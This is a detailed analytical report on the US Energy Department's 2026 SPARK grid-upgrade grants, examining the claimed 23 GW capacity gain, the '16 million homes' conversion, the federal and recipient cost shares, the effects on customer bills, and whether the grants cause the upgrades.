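Three of the four totals are well above 23 GW, and the fourth assumes unusually long low-voltage lines, so DOE probably did not add up a 25% gain in rating on all 21,000 miles. Applicants may have claimed a gain only on selected corridors, as Entergy did, or reported transfer capability, which is often lower than the sum of the ratings. They may also have forecast gains below the goal. With 50-mile, 400 MW lines and a 10% gain from the digital equipment, the total would be almost exactly 23 GW.

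The new wires could account for most of the 23 GW. TVA expects 125 miles of new wire to add about 1,900 MW, or 15.2 MW a mile. At that rate, 1,500 miles would add 22.8 GW, leaving almost nothing for the 21,000 miles of sensors and software. But gains per mile vary greatly, because when heat limits a line, new wire adds the same number of megawatts whether the line is 10 miles long or 40. The match with DOE's total is probably a coincidence, as the project figures also suggest.

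### A check against the projects

The largest figure for a single project appears in *DeWine Announces $273 Million U.S. DOE Grant to Upgrade Ohio's Electric Grid* (Ohio Governor's Office, 2026). Ohio's utility commission estimated that the upgrades could add "the equivalent of 5,820 megawatts" of capacity, about a quarter of the national total.

| Project | Expected gain | How the source describes it |
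|---|---|---|
| Ohio | 5,820 MW | "Equivalent" capacity added to the grid |
| TVA | About 1,900 MW | Transmission capacity |
| Colorado | 490 MW | Power that can cross between two grids |
| Total | About 8,210 MW | 36% of 23 GW |

The other 28 projects would have to add about 14.8 GW, or 530 MW each on average. Oklahoma's direct-current line could supply a good part of that. If it is similar in size to the 1.8 GW line in Wyoming or to a 3 GW line that DOE supported in 2024, the remaining 27 projects would need between 440 and 480 MW each. Two or three 400 MW lines could gain that much from new wires, as could four or five from sensors at DOE's 25% goal. (DOE's sentence attributes the 23 GW to rewiring and grid-enhancing technologies, so it may have left Oklahoma's new line out. The average would then be a little higher.)

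The total is therefore credible as a sum of the applicants' forecasts, but the grid as a whole may not be able to deliver 23 GW more.

Ohio's estimate of 5,820 MW is about a quarter of the 23 GW total. To gain that much at DOE's 25% goal, the state would have to upgrade about 58 lines of 400 MW each, which is possible in a large industrial state. But the governor's office says the upgrades "can" add this amount, which sounds like an estimate of potential, and the word "equivalent" suggests that the commission converted some other benefit into megawatts. If Ohio achieved half of its estimate and every other project met its own, the total would fall to about 20 GW.

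According to the same announcement, the upgrades would eliminate the need for more power plants or transmission lines. They could do so only where a bottleneck keeps existing plants from running, or where planners would otherwise soon build a new line.

It is unclear how much federal money Ohio's estimate relates to. The governor's office says the grant is $273 million, of which $137 million will go to the utility commission. But the reported total for the four state awards leaves room for only about $210 million. Since $137 million is about half of $273 million, the larger figure may be the project's total cost, including the usual 50% match. It could also include separate SPARK grants to Ohio utilities. Either way, the money is for existing high-voltage equipment, so Ohio's project is an upgrade rather than a new line.

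### The 13 GW of August 2024

In August 2024, DOE selected eight projects for about $2.2 billion in GRIP grants and expected them to add nearly 13 GW of capacity. SPARK is meant to add almost twice as much for slightly less federal money, but DOE counted different things in the two totals. The work also differed, since the 2024 projects included about 600 miles of new line as well as more than 400 miles of reconductoring.

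The largest 2024 award, $700 million, went to the North Plains Connector, a new direct-current line between Montana and North Dakota that would carry 3 GW. Its developer, Grid United, is also developing the Three Corners Connector. According to Canary Media, the North Plains line will need an estimated $6 billion and will not be complete before 2032.

Another $389 million was for a New England project that would strengthen the places where offshore wind farms connect to the grid. The American Public Power Association reports that the 13 GW included 4.8 GW of offshore wind, which is the size of the wind farms that could connect. That figure is a poor guide to how much more power could move between two parts of the grid, and the connections will carry no power unless developers build the wind farms. The two projects together make up about 60% of the total.

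DOE selected another 38 projects in October 2024. Utility Dive reports that they would receive nearly $2 billion and increase transmission capacity by more than 7.5 GW. Many of them were meant to protect the grid from fires and storms, for example by burying power lines, which may add no capacity.

| Selections | Projects | Federal money | Total investment | Expected capacity | GW per $1 billion of total investment |
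|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | 8 | About $2.2 billion | About $10 billion | Nearly 13 GW | 1.3 |
| October 2024 | 38 | Nearly $2 billion | Over $4.2 billion | Over 7.5 GW | 1.8 |
| September 2026 (SPARK) | 31 | $1.9 billion | $5.25 billion | Over 23 GW | 4.4 |

By this measure, SPARK gets more than three times as much capacity per dollar as the August 2024 projects. Some of that advantage is surely real, because upgrading an existing line avoids much of the cost of a new one. But the comparison also favours SPARK by leaving out some advantages of new lines. A new 3 GW direct-current line can carry close to 3 GW on a hot, still afternoon, when a dynamic rating may add nothing. The new line can also connect places that had no strong link before. Leaving out the offshore wind would widen the gap, because it would reduce the 2024 projects' capacity to about 8 GW while still counting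 their full cost.

DOE has also added unlike figures together in a larger total. In the announcement that Power Magazine covered, Granholm said the August selections and the programme's first round would together add 50 GW to the grid. That implies about 37 GW from the first round's 58 projects, which had received up to $3.5 billion. More than half of those projects were for smart-grid equipment, and others were for resilience, so the 50 GW is unlikely to be entirely new transfer capability.

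### What would verify the total

DOE already holds much of the information needed to check the 23 GW. Besides the before-and-after values, applicants had to supply each line's conductor type, rating and length, and the substations it connects. They also had to submit a one-page summary and two slides for public release. In August 2024, DOE directed readers to a full list of the projects it had selected, but its SPARK page has no such list.

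A useful list would give, for each project:

- transfer capability before and after, and the two areas or substations between which the applicant measured it
- the season, hour and weather assumed, and separate values for the summer and winter peaks if the project uses dynamic ratings
- the failure that sets the limit, both before and after the upgrade
- any other upgrades that the applicant assumed would go ahead
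- the date when the capacity should become available.

With these, an outside engineer could separate firm capacity from capacity that depends on the weather and spot most of the double counting. A full check would also require running grid operators' network models with none of the selected projects and then with all of them, and comparing how much power could cross each important boundary. The operators would probably have to do this themselves and publish the results, because detailed network models are usually confidential for security reasons.

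The forecast could still change before any work begins. DOE noted in TVA's case that the scope and schedule depend on the final agreement and on permits. DOE can also stop funding a project at set decision points if performance is poor.

Once the equipment is working, measurements can replace forecasts. The rules allow grid resilience recipients to spend part of their budget on instruments that verify transfer capability, and DOE plans to analyse project data through its Metrics and Benefits Program. The most useful records would be the limits that operators applied in each hour, particularly when the lines were full. Higher flows alone would be weak evidence, because flows can also rise with demand. If an operator's limit on a hot, still afternoon in 2031 is 200 MW higher than it would have been without the project, the project has added 200 MW of transfer capability at that time.

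## How 23 gigawatts became 16 million homes

The figure of 16 million homes comes from the Associated Press. Daly wrote that the projects would produce more than 23 GW, "enough to power 16 million homes", and Levy and Daly kept the wording in the fuller report later that day. The Department of Energy repeats the 23 GW on its SPARK page but does not convert it into homes there or in the passage of its September release that gives the total.

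Neither news report gives a source for the 16 million homes figure. The reporters seem more likely to have calculated it themselves, but it could also have come from a DOE briefing. The missing attribution is weak evidence either way, because the reporters also gave no source for the 23 GW in the same sentence, and that figure certainly came from DOE. The Associated Press had also obtained details of the programme before their release, and those may have included a homes figure.

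### The household behind the figure

Dividing 23 GW by 16 million homes gives 1.44 kilowatts (kW) per home. A home that drew that much for all 8,760 hours of the year would use about 12,600 kilowatt-hours (kWh).

The average American home uses less. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA), DOE's statistical agency, calculates this average by dividing the electricity that utilities sell to homes by the number of residential customers. EIA's *2024 Average Monthly Bill* gives 863 kWh a month, or about 10,360 kWh a year, which is an average of 1.18 kW. At that rate, 23 GW would equal the average use of 19.5 million homes.

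The often-quoted average of about 10,800 kWh is older. It comes from EIA's *How much electricity does an American home use?* (2024), which uses 2022 data. At that average, 23 GW would match the use of 18.7 million homes. The same series has no official average for 2025 because EIA ended it with *Electric Sales, Revenue, and Average Price* (2025), though the agency still publishes the underlying data. EIA's *Electric Power Monthly* (2026) puts preliminary residential sales for 2025 at 1,515 billion kWh. If the number of customers grew by about 1%, the average was roughly 10,500 kWh, and 23 GW would match the use of 19.2 million homes.

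The Associated Press figure is about 3 million homes lower than the usual method gives. Losses on the way to the customer don't explain the gap, because they take about 5% of the power and would only lower the estimate from 19.5 million homes to 18.5 million. The Associated Press figure implies that each home uses 12,600 kWh a year, which is typical of South Carolina but not of the country.

A rule of thumb of 700,000 homes per gigawatt better explains the figure, since it gives 16.1 million homes for 23 GW. This is an inference from the arithmetic, because neither DOE nor the Associated Press gives a ratio. Any ratio between about 674,000 and 717,000 would round to 16 million, and 700,000 is the obvious round number in that range.

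Other published ratios are a little higher:

- Lockwood, in *sustainability in hpc*, a collection of notes on the energy use of large computers, quotes 750,000 homes per gigawatt.
- Cook, in *How much is a gigawatt?*, starts from a home that uses 1,200 watts and rounds to 800,000.
- DOE equated 67 GW with 50 million homes in the Department of Energy's *2024 Wrap-Up*, which works out to 746,000 per gigawatt.
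- For the grant programme that became SPARK, BIC Magazine's *DOE announces additional 2B to protect the grid* reports 55 GW and more than 40 million homes, or at least 727,000 per gigawatt.

At DOE's two earlier ratios, 23 GW would power 16.7 million or 17.2 million homes. Both round to 17 million, which is weak evidence that the 16 million figure did not come from DOE's usual conversion. But someone could have rounded the lower result down to 16 million.

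### Full lines in every hour

All of these conversions follow the same formula:

homes = added capacity × average share in use / average demand per home

The figure of 16 million homes is based on using all 23 gigawatts every hour of the year. The upgraded lines would then carry an extra 201 billion kWh a year, about 5% of the electricity sold in the United States in 2025.

Power lines rarely run at full capacity all year. If the new capacity were half used on average, it would carry enough electricity for 9.7 million homes at the 2024 rate of use. If operators needed it only in the 5% of hours that account for most of the country's congestion costs, it would carry enough for about 1 million. Relieving congestion in those hours can still be worth the money, so annual household use is a poor measure of such a line's value.

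Power stations would also have to generate the 201 billion kWh, since the SPARK projects generate nothing. In November 2026 EIA forecast that American generation would grow by 114 billion kWh in 2026 and 56 billion in 2027, a total of 170 billion, which is less than the lines could carry. Existing plants could supply some of the difference, but mostly when demand is low and they have output to spare.

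### Average demand and peak demand

The remaining assumption is the demand per home, an average of 1.18 kW. That average includes April nights, when a home may run little more than a refrigerator, and August afternoons with the air conditioning on. The grid has to meet peak demand, so utilities size lines for it.

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid for about 90% of the state's demand. According to its *Fact Sheet* (2025), one megawatt serves about 250 residential customers during peak hours, or 4 kW each. At that rate, 23 GW would serve about 5.75 million homes, just over a third of the published figure.

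The 4 kW figure is an average across many homes at the same moment. A single house can draw far more when its oven, dryer and air conditioner run together, but few neighbours do this at the same time, so the grid never has to supply every home's maximum at once.

| Demand assumed per home | Kilowatts | Homes matched by 23 GW |
|---|---|---|
| California, average for 2024 | 0.69 | 33 million |
| United States, April 2024 | 0.92 | 25 million |
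| United States, average for 2024 | 1.18 | 19.5 million |
| Implied by the Associated Press figure | 1.44 | 16 million |
| United States, July 2024 | 1.55 | 15 million |
| Louisiana, average for 2024 | 1.65 | 14 million |
| Texas, peak hours | 4.0 | 5.75 million |

Texas is hotter than most of the country, and its homes use more electricity all year. Their peak demand is about 2.7 times their average. If the same ratio held nationally, the typical American home would draw about 3.1 kW at the peak, and 23 GW would serve roughly 7 million homes. The ratio probably differs in states with mild summers or gas heating, so this is only a rough guide to how much the 16 million figure should be corrected.

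Even 7 million could be too high, because dynamic line ratings may add little on a hot afternoon.

### The same power in data centres

DOE wanted the state projects to "facilitate development of new large loads", and data centres are the main example in the news coverage. A big data centre runs day and night, so its peak demand is much closer to its average than a home's is. Converting gigawatts into a number of data centres therefore depends less on which of the two figures is used.

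The number of data centres that 23 GW could supply depends on their size. Large ones can need 100 MW or more, according to the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, and 23 GW would supply about 230 centres using 100 MW each. The Colorado Sun (2025) cites a Pew Research Center estimate that a typical AI-focused "hyperscale" centre uses as much electricity as 100,000 households. That is about 120 MW on average, so 23 GW would supply about 190 such centres.

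The largest new sites are ten times bigger. Cook puts OpenAI's Stargate data centre at 1.2 GW, so 23 GW would run 19 data centres of that size. The customer near PPL's Montour substation expects to need about 1.5 GW by 2032, and about 15 such customers would use all 23 GW.

The choice of equivalent makes a large difference. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* equates the electricity needed by Stargate's site in Abilene, Texas, with that used by the population of Seattle, about 800,000 people. At 700,000 homes per gigawatt, the site's 1.2 GW would power 840,000 homes, with about 2 million people living in them. The figures probably differ because a count of homes leaves out the electricity people use at work, in shops and through the factories that supply them.

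The capacity is also spread across 26 states, while a data centre needs its power in one place. Colorado's 490 MW would be too little for a site of Stargate's size. TVA's expected gain of 1,900 MW could in principle supply one, if all the upgraded lines helped to serve it.

### Who would use the added capacity

Expressing the new capacity in household equivalents doesn't reserve any of it for households. The added power goes to whichever connected customers use it. American households bought 37% of the electricity sold in 2025. If they took the same share of the new capacity, they would get 8.6 of the 23 GW, and businesses and factories would get nearly all the rest.

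Homes may well account for a smaller share of the growth. According to EIA, sales to homes fell by 0.6% in the first half of 2026 compared with a year earlier, while sales to commercial customers, a category that includes most data centres, rose by 3.3%. Weather affects home use from year to year, so one half-year is weak evidence of a trend. But the country's 143 million residential customers already have a supply, and there is little sign in these figures of 16 million homes waiting for power.

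Households could still gain from capacity that a data centre uses. If the data centre is coming anyway, a stronger line may spare its neighbours from shortages or from paying for more expensive power stations nearby. The benefit is less clear if the extra capacity attracts the data centre in the first place.

### The 100 million Americans

The Department of Energy gave a much larger count of beneficiaries in September, saying the projects would "improve grid reliability and lower electricity costs for approximately 100 million Americans". Levy and Daly, citing officials, wrote more cautiously that the upgrades "could" do so.

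The 100 million is a count of people. At about 2.5 people per household, that is about 40 million homes, two and a half times the Associated Press figure, so the two numbers can't describe the same group. The 100 million also can't be everyone in the 26 states. Published project details name 16 of those states, which already exceed 40 million homes, with 57 million residential customers by EIA's count, or 44 million without Texas.

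DOE most likely reached the 100 million figure by adding up the people served by the participating utilities. It seems to have used a similar method in its October announcement about TVA's other grant, where it expected 2.5 GW of added capacity to help 2.58 million "families and businesses". At 700,000 homes per gigawatt, that capacity would supply 1.75 million homes, so DOE probably counted customers in the area rather than converting the gigawatts. If it counted the 100 million the same way, that figure can include people who receive none of the added power.

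DOE has published no estimate of what any of them would save, but congestion costs give a rough idea of the scale. If the projects removed a tenth of the $11 billion national total for 2023, all of the saving reached customers, and homes received 37% of it, in line with their share of sales, 40 million homes would each save about $10 a year, or 0.6% of the average bill of $1,707. This estimate excludes what customers may pay towards the recipients' share of the projects, as well as the potentially larger savings from having fewer power cuts and building fewer power stations. Most of the savings would go to places behind the worst bottlenecks.

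Bills will probably rise with or without the projects. EIA's November forecast has the average residential price rising from 17.2 cents per kWh in 2025 to 18.7 cents in 2027, which would add about $155 a year for a home that uses 10,360 kWh. DOE's claim of lower costs can still be true if bills rise less than they would have otherwise, but customers could not see that from their bills. Testing the claim would require modeling prices with and without the upgrades.

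## How $1.9 billion of federal money fits inside $5.25 billion

The Department of Energy (DOE) plans to pay $1.9 billion towards the 31 projects and the recipients $3.35 billion, for a total of $5.25 billion. The federal share is 36%. In September, DOE said that the projects "will receive $5.25 billion in total", which is odd wording because most of that money is the recipients' own.

Some headlines presented the full $5.25 billion as federal spending. Amir's (2026) article for the technology site TechRadar is titled *US government reveals $5.25 billion spending on boosting national grid*, although its summary line puts the federal money at nearly $2 billion. Mishra's (2026) article is titled *US DoE plans to invest $5.25bn in 31 electricity grid upgrades*, and its summary line mentions federal funding without giving the amount.

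Enerdata's *US DOE announces USD5.25bn funding for grid projects to unlock 23 GW* (2026) contains a different error. It gives the recipients' part as $2.35 billion, which adds up with DOE's $1.9 billion to only $4.25 billion, $1 billion short of the total in the same sentence. DOE's release and programme page both give $3.35 billion, so Enerdata probably mistyped one digit. Using the wrong figure would raise the federal share to 45%.

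Three later announcements concern money that is not part of the SPARK total. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Backs Major Grid Expansion Across Eight States* (2026) covers $250 million for the Tennessee Valley Authority's other project, and its *Energy Department Announces New Investments to Strengthen America's Power Grid* (2026) covers about $967 million for states, territories and tribes. In November, *Feds back $4B project to connect eastern and western electricity grids* (Bleizeffer, 2026) reported federal backing for a $4 billion line in Wyoming. The $4 billion is the project's cost, and the federal contribution may be much smaller.

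### What the recipients had to contribute

The funding notice reproduced on Grantable normally requires recipients to cover at least half of a project's total cost. Small utilities in the grid resilience area must cover at least a quarter. These are utilities that sell no more than 4 million megawatt-hours a year, about as much electricity as 386,000 average homes use in that time.

For grid resilience, the 2021 infrastructure law expresses the requirement as a match, which is a percentage of the federal money. DOE converts it into a cost share, a percentage of the whole project:

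cost share = match / (1 + match)

A 100% match is therefore a 50% cost share, and a match of one third is a 25% cost share. For SPARK as a whole, the recipients' $3.35 billion is a 176% match, or a 64% cost share. Confusing the two percentages can change a project's apparent cost by hundreds of millions of dollars, as with the "80% match" reported for Colorado.

DOE set a budget for each of the three topic areas before it received any applications. The table shows those budgets, the expected award sizes, and the minimum recipients would have to contribute if DOE spent each budget in full. The last column is calculated from the rules.

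| Topic area | Federal budget | Expected size of each award | Minimum cost share | Least the recipients could add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid resilience | $427 million | $10–100 million | 50%, or 25% for small utilities | $342 million |
| Smart grid | $614 million | $10–50 million | 50% | $614 million |
| Grid innovation | $862 million | $100–250 million | 50% | $862 million |
| Total | $1,903 million | | | $1,818 million |

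The grid resilience figure is lower than its budget because the law reserves 30% of that money, about $128 million, for small utilities, which would have to add only $43 million.

If every recipient had contributed the minimum, the projects would have cost about $3.7 billion in total and DOE would have paid 51%. The recipients are contributing about $1.5 billion more than the minimum.

### Why their share is well above half

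The caps on award size explain much of the difference. Once a project costs more than twice the cap for its topic area, the federal share has to fall below half:

largest federal share = the lower of 50% and (cap / total cost)

With a $250 million cap, DOE can pay half the cost of a $500 million state project but at most a quarter of a $1 billion one. In the smart grid area, where the cap is $50 million, the federal share falls below half once a project costs more than $100 million.

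A second cap limits each grid resilience grant from DOE to what the applicant spent in the previous three years on making disruptions less likely or less harmful. A utility that spent $30 million on such work can receive at most $30 million, so it would have to cover at least 70% of a $100 million project. The rule favours utilities that already spend heavily. PPL's grant of up to $71.5 million is above the expected maximum for smart grid projects, so it probably comes from the resilience budget. If so, PPL must have spent at least that much on resilience in the previous three years.

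Colorado's project has the largest known effect on the overall share, with $250 million of federal money in a total of $1.2 billion. Without it, the other 30 projects would cost $4.05 billion, and DOE would pay 41%. Two smaller projects are at or near the 50% limit. DOE would pay half the cost of the Tennessee Valley Authority's project, and Pitch Aeronautics has asked for 49%. Since 41% is below the limit, some of the other recipients must also be contributing well over the minimum. Oklahoma's is probably one of them, because a 300-mile direct-current line with two converter stations could easily cost more than $500 million.

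DOE also selected only 31 projects, fewer than the 33 to 58 it had planned. If the four state agencies won all the grid innovation awards, 27 projects share the other two budgets, for which DOE had expected at least 30. Making fewer awards from the same budgets makes each one larger on average, and larger projects are more likely to reach a cap.

A high contribution from recipients can make a programme look more effective than it is, because one expensive project can change the average. For the eight projects that DOE selected in August 2024, the federal share was 22%. One of them was Clean Path New York, for which the American Public Power Association lists $30 million from DOE and $3.2 billion from the recipient. The grant is less than 1% of that project's cost, so it is unlikely to have attracted the rest of the money. Without Clean Path, the federal share would be 32%.

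### Where recipients can get the money

The rules limit what counts as a contribution. Recipients can't use other federal grants, money from DOE's loan programme or anything backed by a DOE loan guarantee. They also can't count tax credits they haven't yet received, or income the project might earn after the grant period ends. They can use ordinary borrowing, and other federal loans if the terms of those loans permit it.

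Most of the $3.35 billion should therefore come from outside the federal budget. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) is unusual because the federal government owns it, but it pays for its power system from electricity sales and borrowing. The notice specifically allowed TVA to apply for resilience money.

A company can thus borrow its share or raise it from shareholders during construction, and collect the money from customers later, as long as it leaves that future income out of its cost-share calculation.

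### Who pays the recipients' part

Electricity customers will eventually pay for most of the projects. The Associated Press lists the recipients as utilities, cooperatives and four state agencies. The state agencies work with companies that pay most or all of the remaining cost. Most of the Colorado project's cost will be passed on to customers, according to Jaffe.

An investor-owned utility cannot simply add the bill for a new line to next month's charges. It records the cost as an asset, and regulators let it recover that cost over the asset's life, along with a return on the part it has not yet recovered. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission usually sets the rates for transmission, and state commissions oversee the retail bills that include them. Leaving aside taxes and maintenance, the yearly charge is

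charge = depreciation + rate of return × cost not yet recovered

Depreciation pays back the original cost in instalments. The return covers interest to lenders and profit for shareholders. If half the money comes from shareholders who are allowed 10%, and half from lenders who charge 5%, the overall return is 7.5%.

Suppose a utility spends $100 million on new wires that will last 40 years. The table compares what customers pay with and without a federal grant that covers half the cost. The figures are illustrative, and actual returns and lifetimes differ.

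| | No grant | $50 million grant |
|---|---|---|
| Utility's own investment | $100 million | $50 million |
| Depreciation in the first year | $2.5 million | $1.25 million |
| Return in the first year | $7.5 million | $3.75 million |
| Total charge in the first year | $10 million | $5 million |
| Total charge over 40 years | $254 million | $127 million |

The grant halves the charge because utilities normally have to deduct grant money from the recorded cost of the equipment, so they earn no return on the government's half. Customers save $127 million over 40 years, but much of that comes decades from now. Discounted at the same 7.5%, the savings are worth exactly the $50 million that taxpayers provided.

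Shareholders would earn $5 million in the first year without the grant and $2.5 million with it. The grant therefore reduces the utility's profit if the utility would have built the project anyway and its regulators would have approved the full cost. A utility gains more from a grant when regulators might otherwise reject the project as too expensive, or when the grant frees money for other investments.

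Cooperatives and public utilities have no shareholders to pay, but they still recover their costs and interest from the people they serve. A private developer such as Grid United, which plans the Three Corners Connector, may instead sell the right to use its line, often to utilities or power companies that try to recover the expense from their own customers. If a utility pays for software by subscription, regulators usually treat the payments as an operating expense, which customers repay without also paying the utility a return.

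#### What this could add to a household bill

The first-year charge in the example is 10% of what the utility invested. At that rate, the recipients' $3.35 billion would cost customers about $335 million in the first year. If homes paid 37% of that, in line with their share of electricity sales, they would pay $124 million. DOE expects 100 million people to benefit, who live in roughly 40 million homes, so each home would pay about $3.

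The earlier estimate was a saving of about $10 a year per home, assuming the projects removed a tenth of national congestion costs. Subtracting the new charge leaves about $7. The net saving would vary widely by location. Customers behind a bad bottleneck could save far more than average, while others might pay for a line that hardly changes their prices. Taxes and maintenance would raise the charge, though new data centres would lower it for everyone else if they paid a fair part of the cost.

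If the recipients built all the projects without grants, the first-year charge would be about $525 million, or nearly $5 per home. The federal money therefore saves each of these homes less than $2 a year in equipment charges. It comes from taxpayers throughout the country, including those in the 24 states without a project.

### From selection to a signed award

In September, DOE only chose which applicants it would negotiate with, though news reports often say it has "awarded" the money. Each selected applicant still needs a signed cooperative agreement, a type of federal award in which the agency stays involved in the work. The amount, scope and schedule can all change until the agreement is signed.

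DOE planned to make the awards between October 2026 and January 2027. Projects can then run for up to 48 months, so the last of them should finish between October 2030 and January 2031. Recipients that start work before signing normally do so at their own risk, which may delay some of the projects that Energy Secretary Chris Wright wanted to begin right away.

By early December, the award period was about half over. DOE's programme page still lists only expected awards, with no signed agreements. In October, the awards to TVA and Pitch still depended on signed agreements, and TVA's award also depended on environmental, regulatory and tribal reviews. Thakore had reported that Colorado's award would take months. None of these accounts mentions a SPARK project that has withdrawn or lost its selection.

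The timetable is tighter than in earlier rounds. DOE chose 58 projects in October 2023, in the first round of GRIP, the wider programme that includes SPARK. By November 2024, about 13 months later, it had issued 54 awards, according to DOE slides. For SPARK, it allowed about four months from selection to the last award. There are fewer projects this time, and DOE warned applicants in its webinar slides to be ready for fast negotiations. But several of the projects are large and involve more than one state. If the last award slipped to autumn 2027, its 48 months would run until autumn 2031.

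Most selections also seem to lead to awards. In the first round, 54 of 58 had done so by November 2024, and some of the other four may only have been late. The status of the earlier awards since then is less clear. Utility Dive reported in March 2026 that GRIP had announced about $7.4 billion by late 2024, and that DOE did not immediately answer questions about the status of those awards.

As DOE signs the agreements, a single withdrawal could change SPARK's totals by very different percentages. If Colorado's negotiations failed, the $5.25 billion total cost would fall by 23%, the federal money by 13% and the 23 gigawatts (GW) of capacity by only 2%. If TVA withdrew, by contrast, capacity would fall by 8% and the total cost by 3%.

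### Whether the grants cause the upgrades

The federal money adds capacity only if it changes what recipients build or when they build it. Levy and Daly report that Wright did not know whether the projects would have gone ahead without the money, and that he said the recipients of many grants had not "quite pulled the trigger".

That uncertainty greatly affects how much capacity the government is buying. If the grants caused all 23 GW, each gigawatt would cost DOE about $83 million. The table shows how that cost rises if some of the capacity would have been added without the grants, assuming for simplicity that every gigawatt costs the same.

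| Share of capacity caused by the grants | Capacity caused | Federal cost per GW caused |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 23 GW | $83 million |
| 50% | 11.5 GW | $165 million |
| 36% | 8.3 GW | $228 million |
| 25% | 5.75 GW | $330 million |

If 36% of the new capacity depends on the grants, the federal cost per additional gigawatt equals the full cost of building one, about $228 million ($5.25 billion divided by 23). Below that share, DOE could have got the same extra capacity for less by paying the full cost of the projects that needed help and giving nothing to the rest. But it would have had to know which projects those were, and every applicant has a reason to say that its project depends on the grant.

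At least some of the work would apparently have happened eventually without the grants. PPL was planning rebuilds near its Montour substation before SPARK existed, and Xcel already had the Colorado work in its ten-year plan. Industrial Info Resources is tracking $15 billion of rewiring and rebuilding. Even if that includes everything in SPARK, nearly $10 billion of such work is in development without these grants, although owners don't complete every project they plan.

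DOE also wanted, among other outcomes, a payback period of ten years or less. A project that pays for itself that quickly should often be worth building without a grant. Utilities may still pass it over, because customers get most of the savings from lower congestion while the utility does the work and takes the risk. A grant might change that decision, but so might a rule that lets the utility keep part of the savings, which would cost taxpayers nothing.

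#### Building sooner

A grant can also bring a project forward, as Colorado's energy office expects, but the benefit can be much smaller than the grant. Suppose a $100 million upgrade would save customers $12 million a year, and a grant gets it built three years earlier. At a discount rate of 7.5%, the three extra years of savings are worth about $31.2 million today. Spending the $100 million three years sooner costs about $19.5 million, so the net gain is about $11.7 million. If the grant is $50 million, most of it only moves costs from the utility's customers to taxpayers.

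Finishing an upgrade sooner is worth more where demand is growing fast. If the same upgrade prevented a shortage, or let a large factory open three years earlier, the gain could exceed the whole grant. This is the best argument for paying utilities to do work they had already planned. It is strongest for projects near new data centres or at severe bottlenecks, and weaker for a line that has little congestion and was due for replacement anyway.

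#### What the industry groups think

The WATT Coalition, a trade association for grid-enhancing technologies, welcomed the programme from the start. Its executive director, Julia Selker, said in North American Clean Energy's *Federal Funding Will Support Advanced Transmission Technologies* that the technologies could save billions of dollars if utilities adopted them nationwide. She expected the money to make utilities more ambitious and quicker to act. After the September selections, she called the projects and the scale of the investment significant, but said American utilities still lagged behind those in places such as Europe, despite earlier federal spending on development and testing.

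Drew Maloney, who heads the Edison Electric Institute, responded that for-profit utilities already make a "significant investment" in new technology every year.

Both groups have a stake in the outcome, since the coalition's members sell the equipment and the institute's members can receive the grants. Utilities may need less federal help if they already invest as much as Maloney suggests. If they lag as far behind as Selker believes, the grants could change more of what they do, but earlier federal money evidently did not solve the problem. Both views can be right, because a utility may spend heavily on new equipment while buying very few sensors. Grants for sensors and software are therefore more likely to fund work that would not otherwise happen than grants for rebuilding old lines, which utilities already have reasons to do.

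#### How to find out

DOE asked applicants to describe in their concept papers how federal funding would affect their projects, so it has some evidence that outsiders lack. The answers are hardly neutral, but DOE could compare them with what the same companies had told regulators about their plans before March 2026. If a utility had already promised to rebuild a line by 2029, a grant that requires completion by 2031 does little to make the rebuild happen.

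The rejected applications would provide a better test. Researchers could track how many of the projects that narrowly missed selection are built anyway, and how soon. If most are in service by 2031, the grants probably changed little for the similar projects that won, but if most are still only planned, the money mattered. Ameren's proposed line across Missouri, which seems to have missed out on the full grant it sought, could be one such case. One line would prove little, but comparing dozens of applications could give a reasonable estimate of the grants' effect. DOE would have to release the scores and the names of the unsuccessful projects, or share them confidentially with an independent evaluator.
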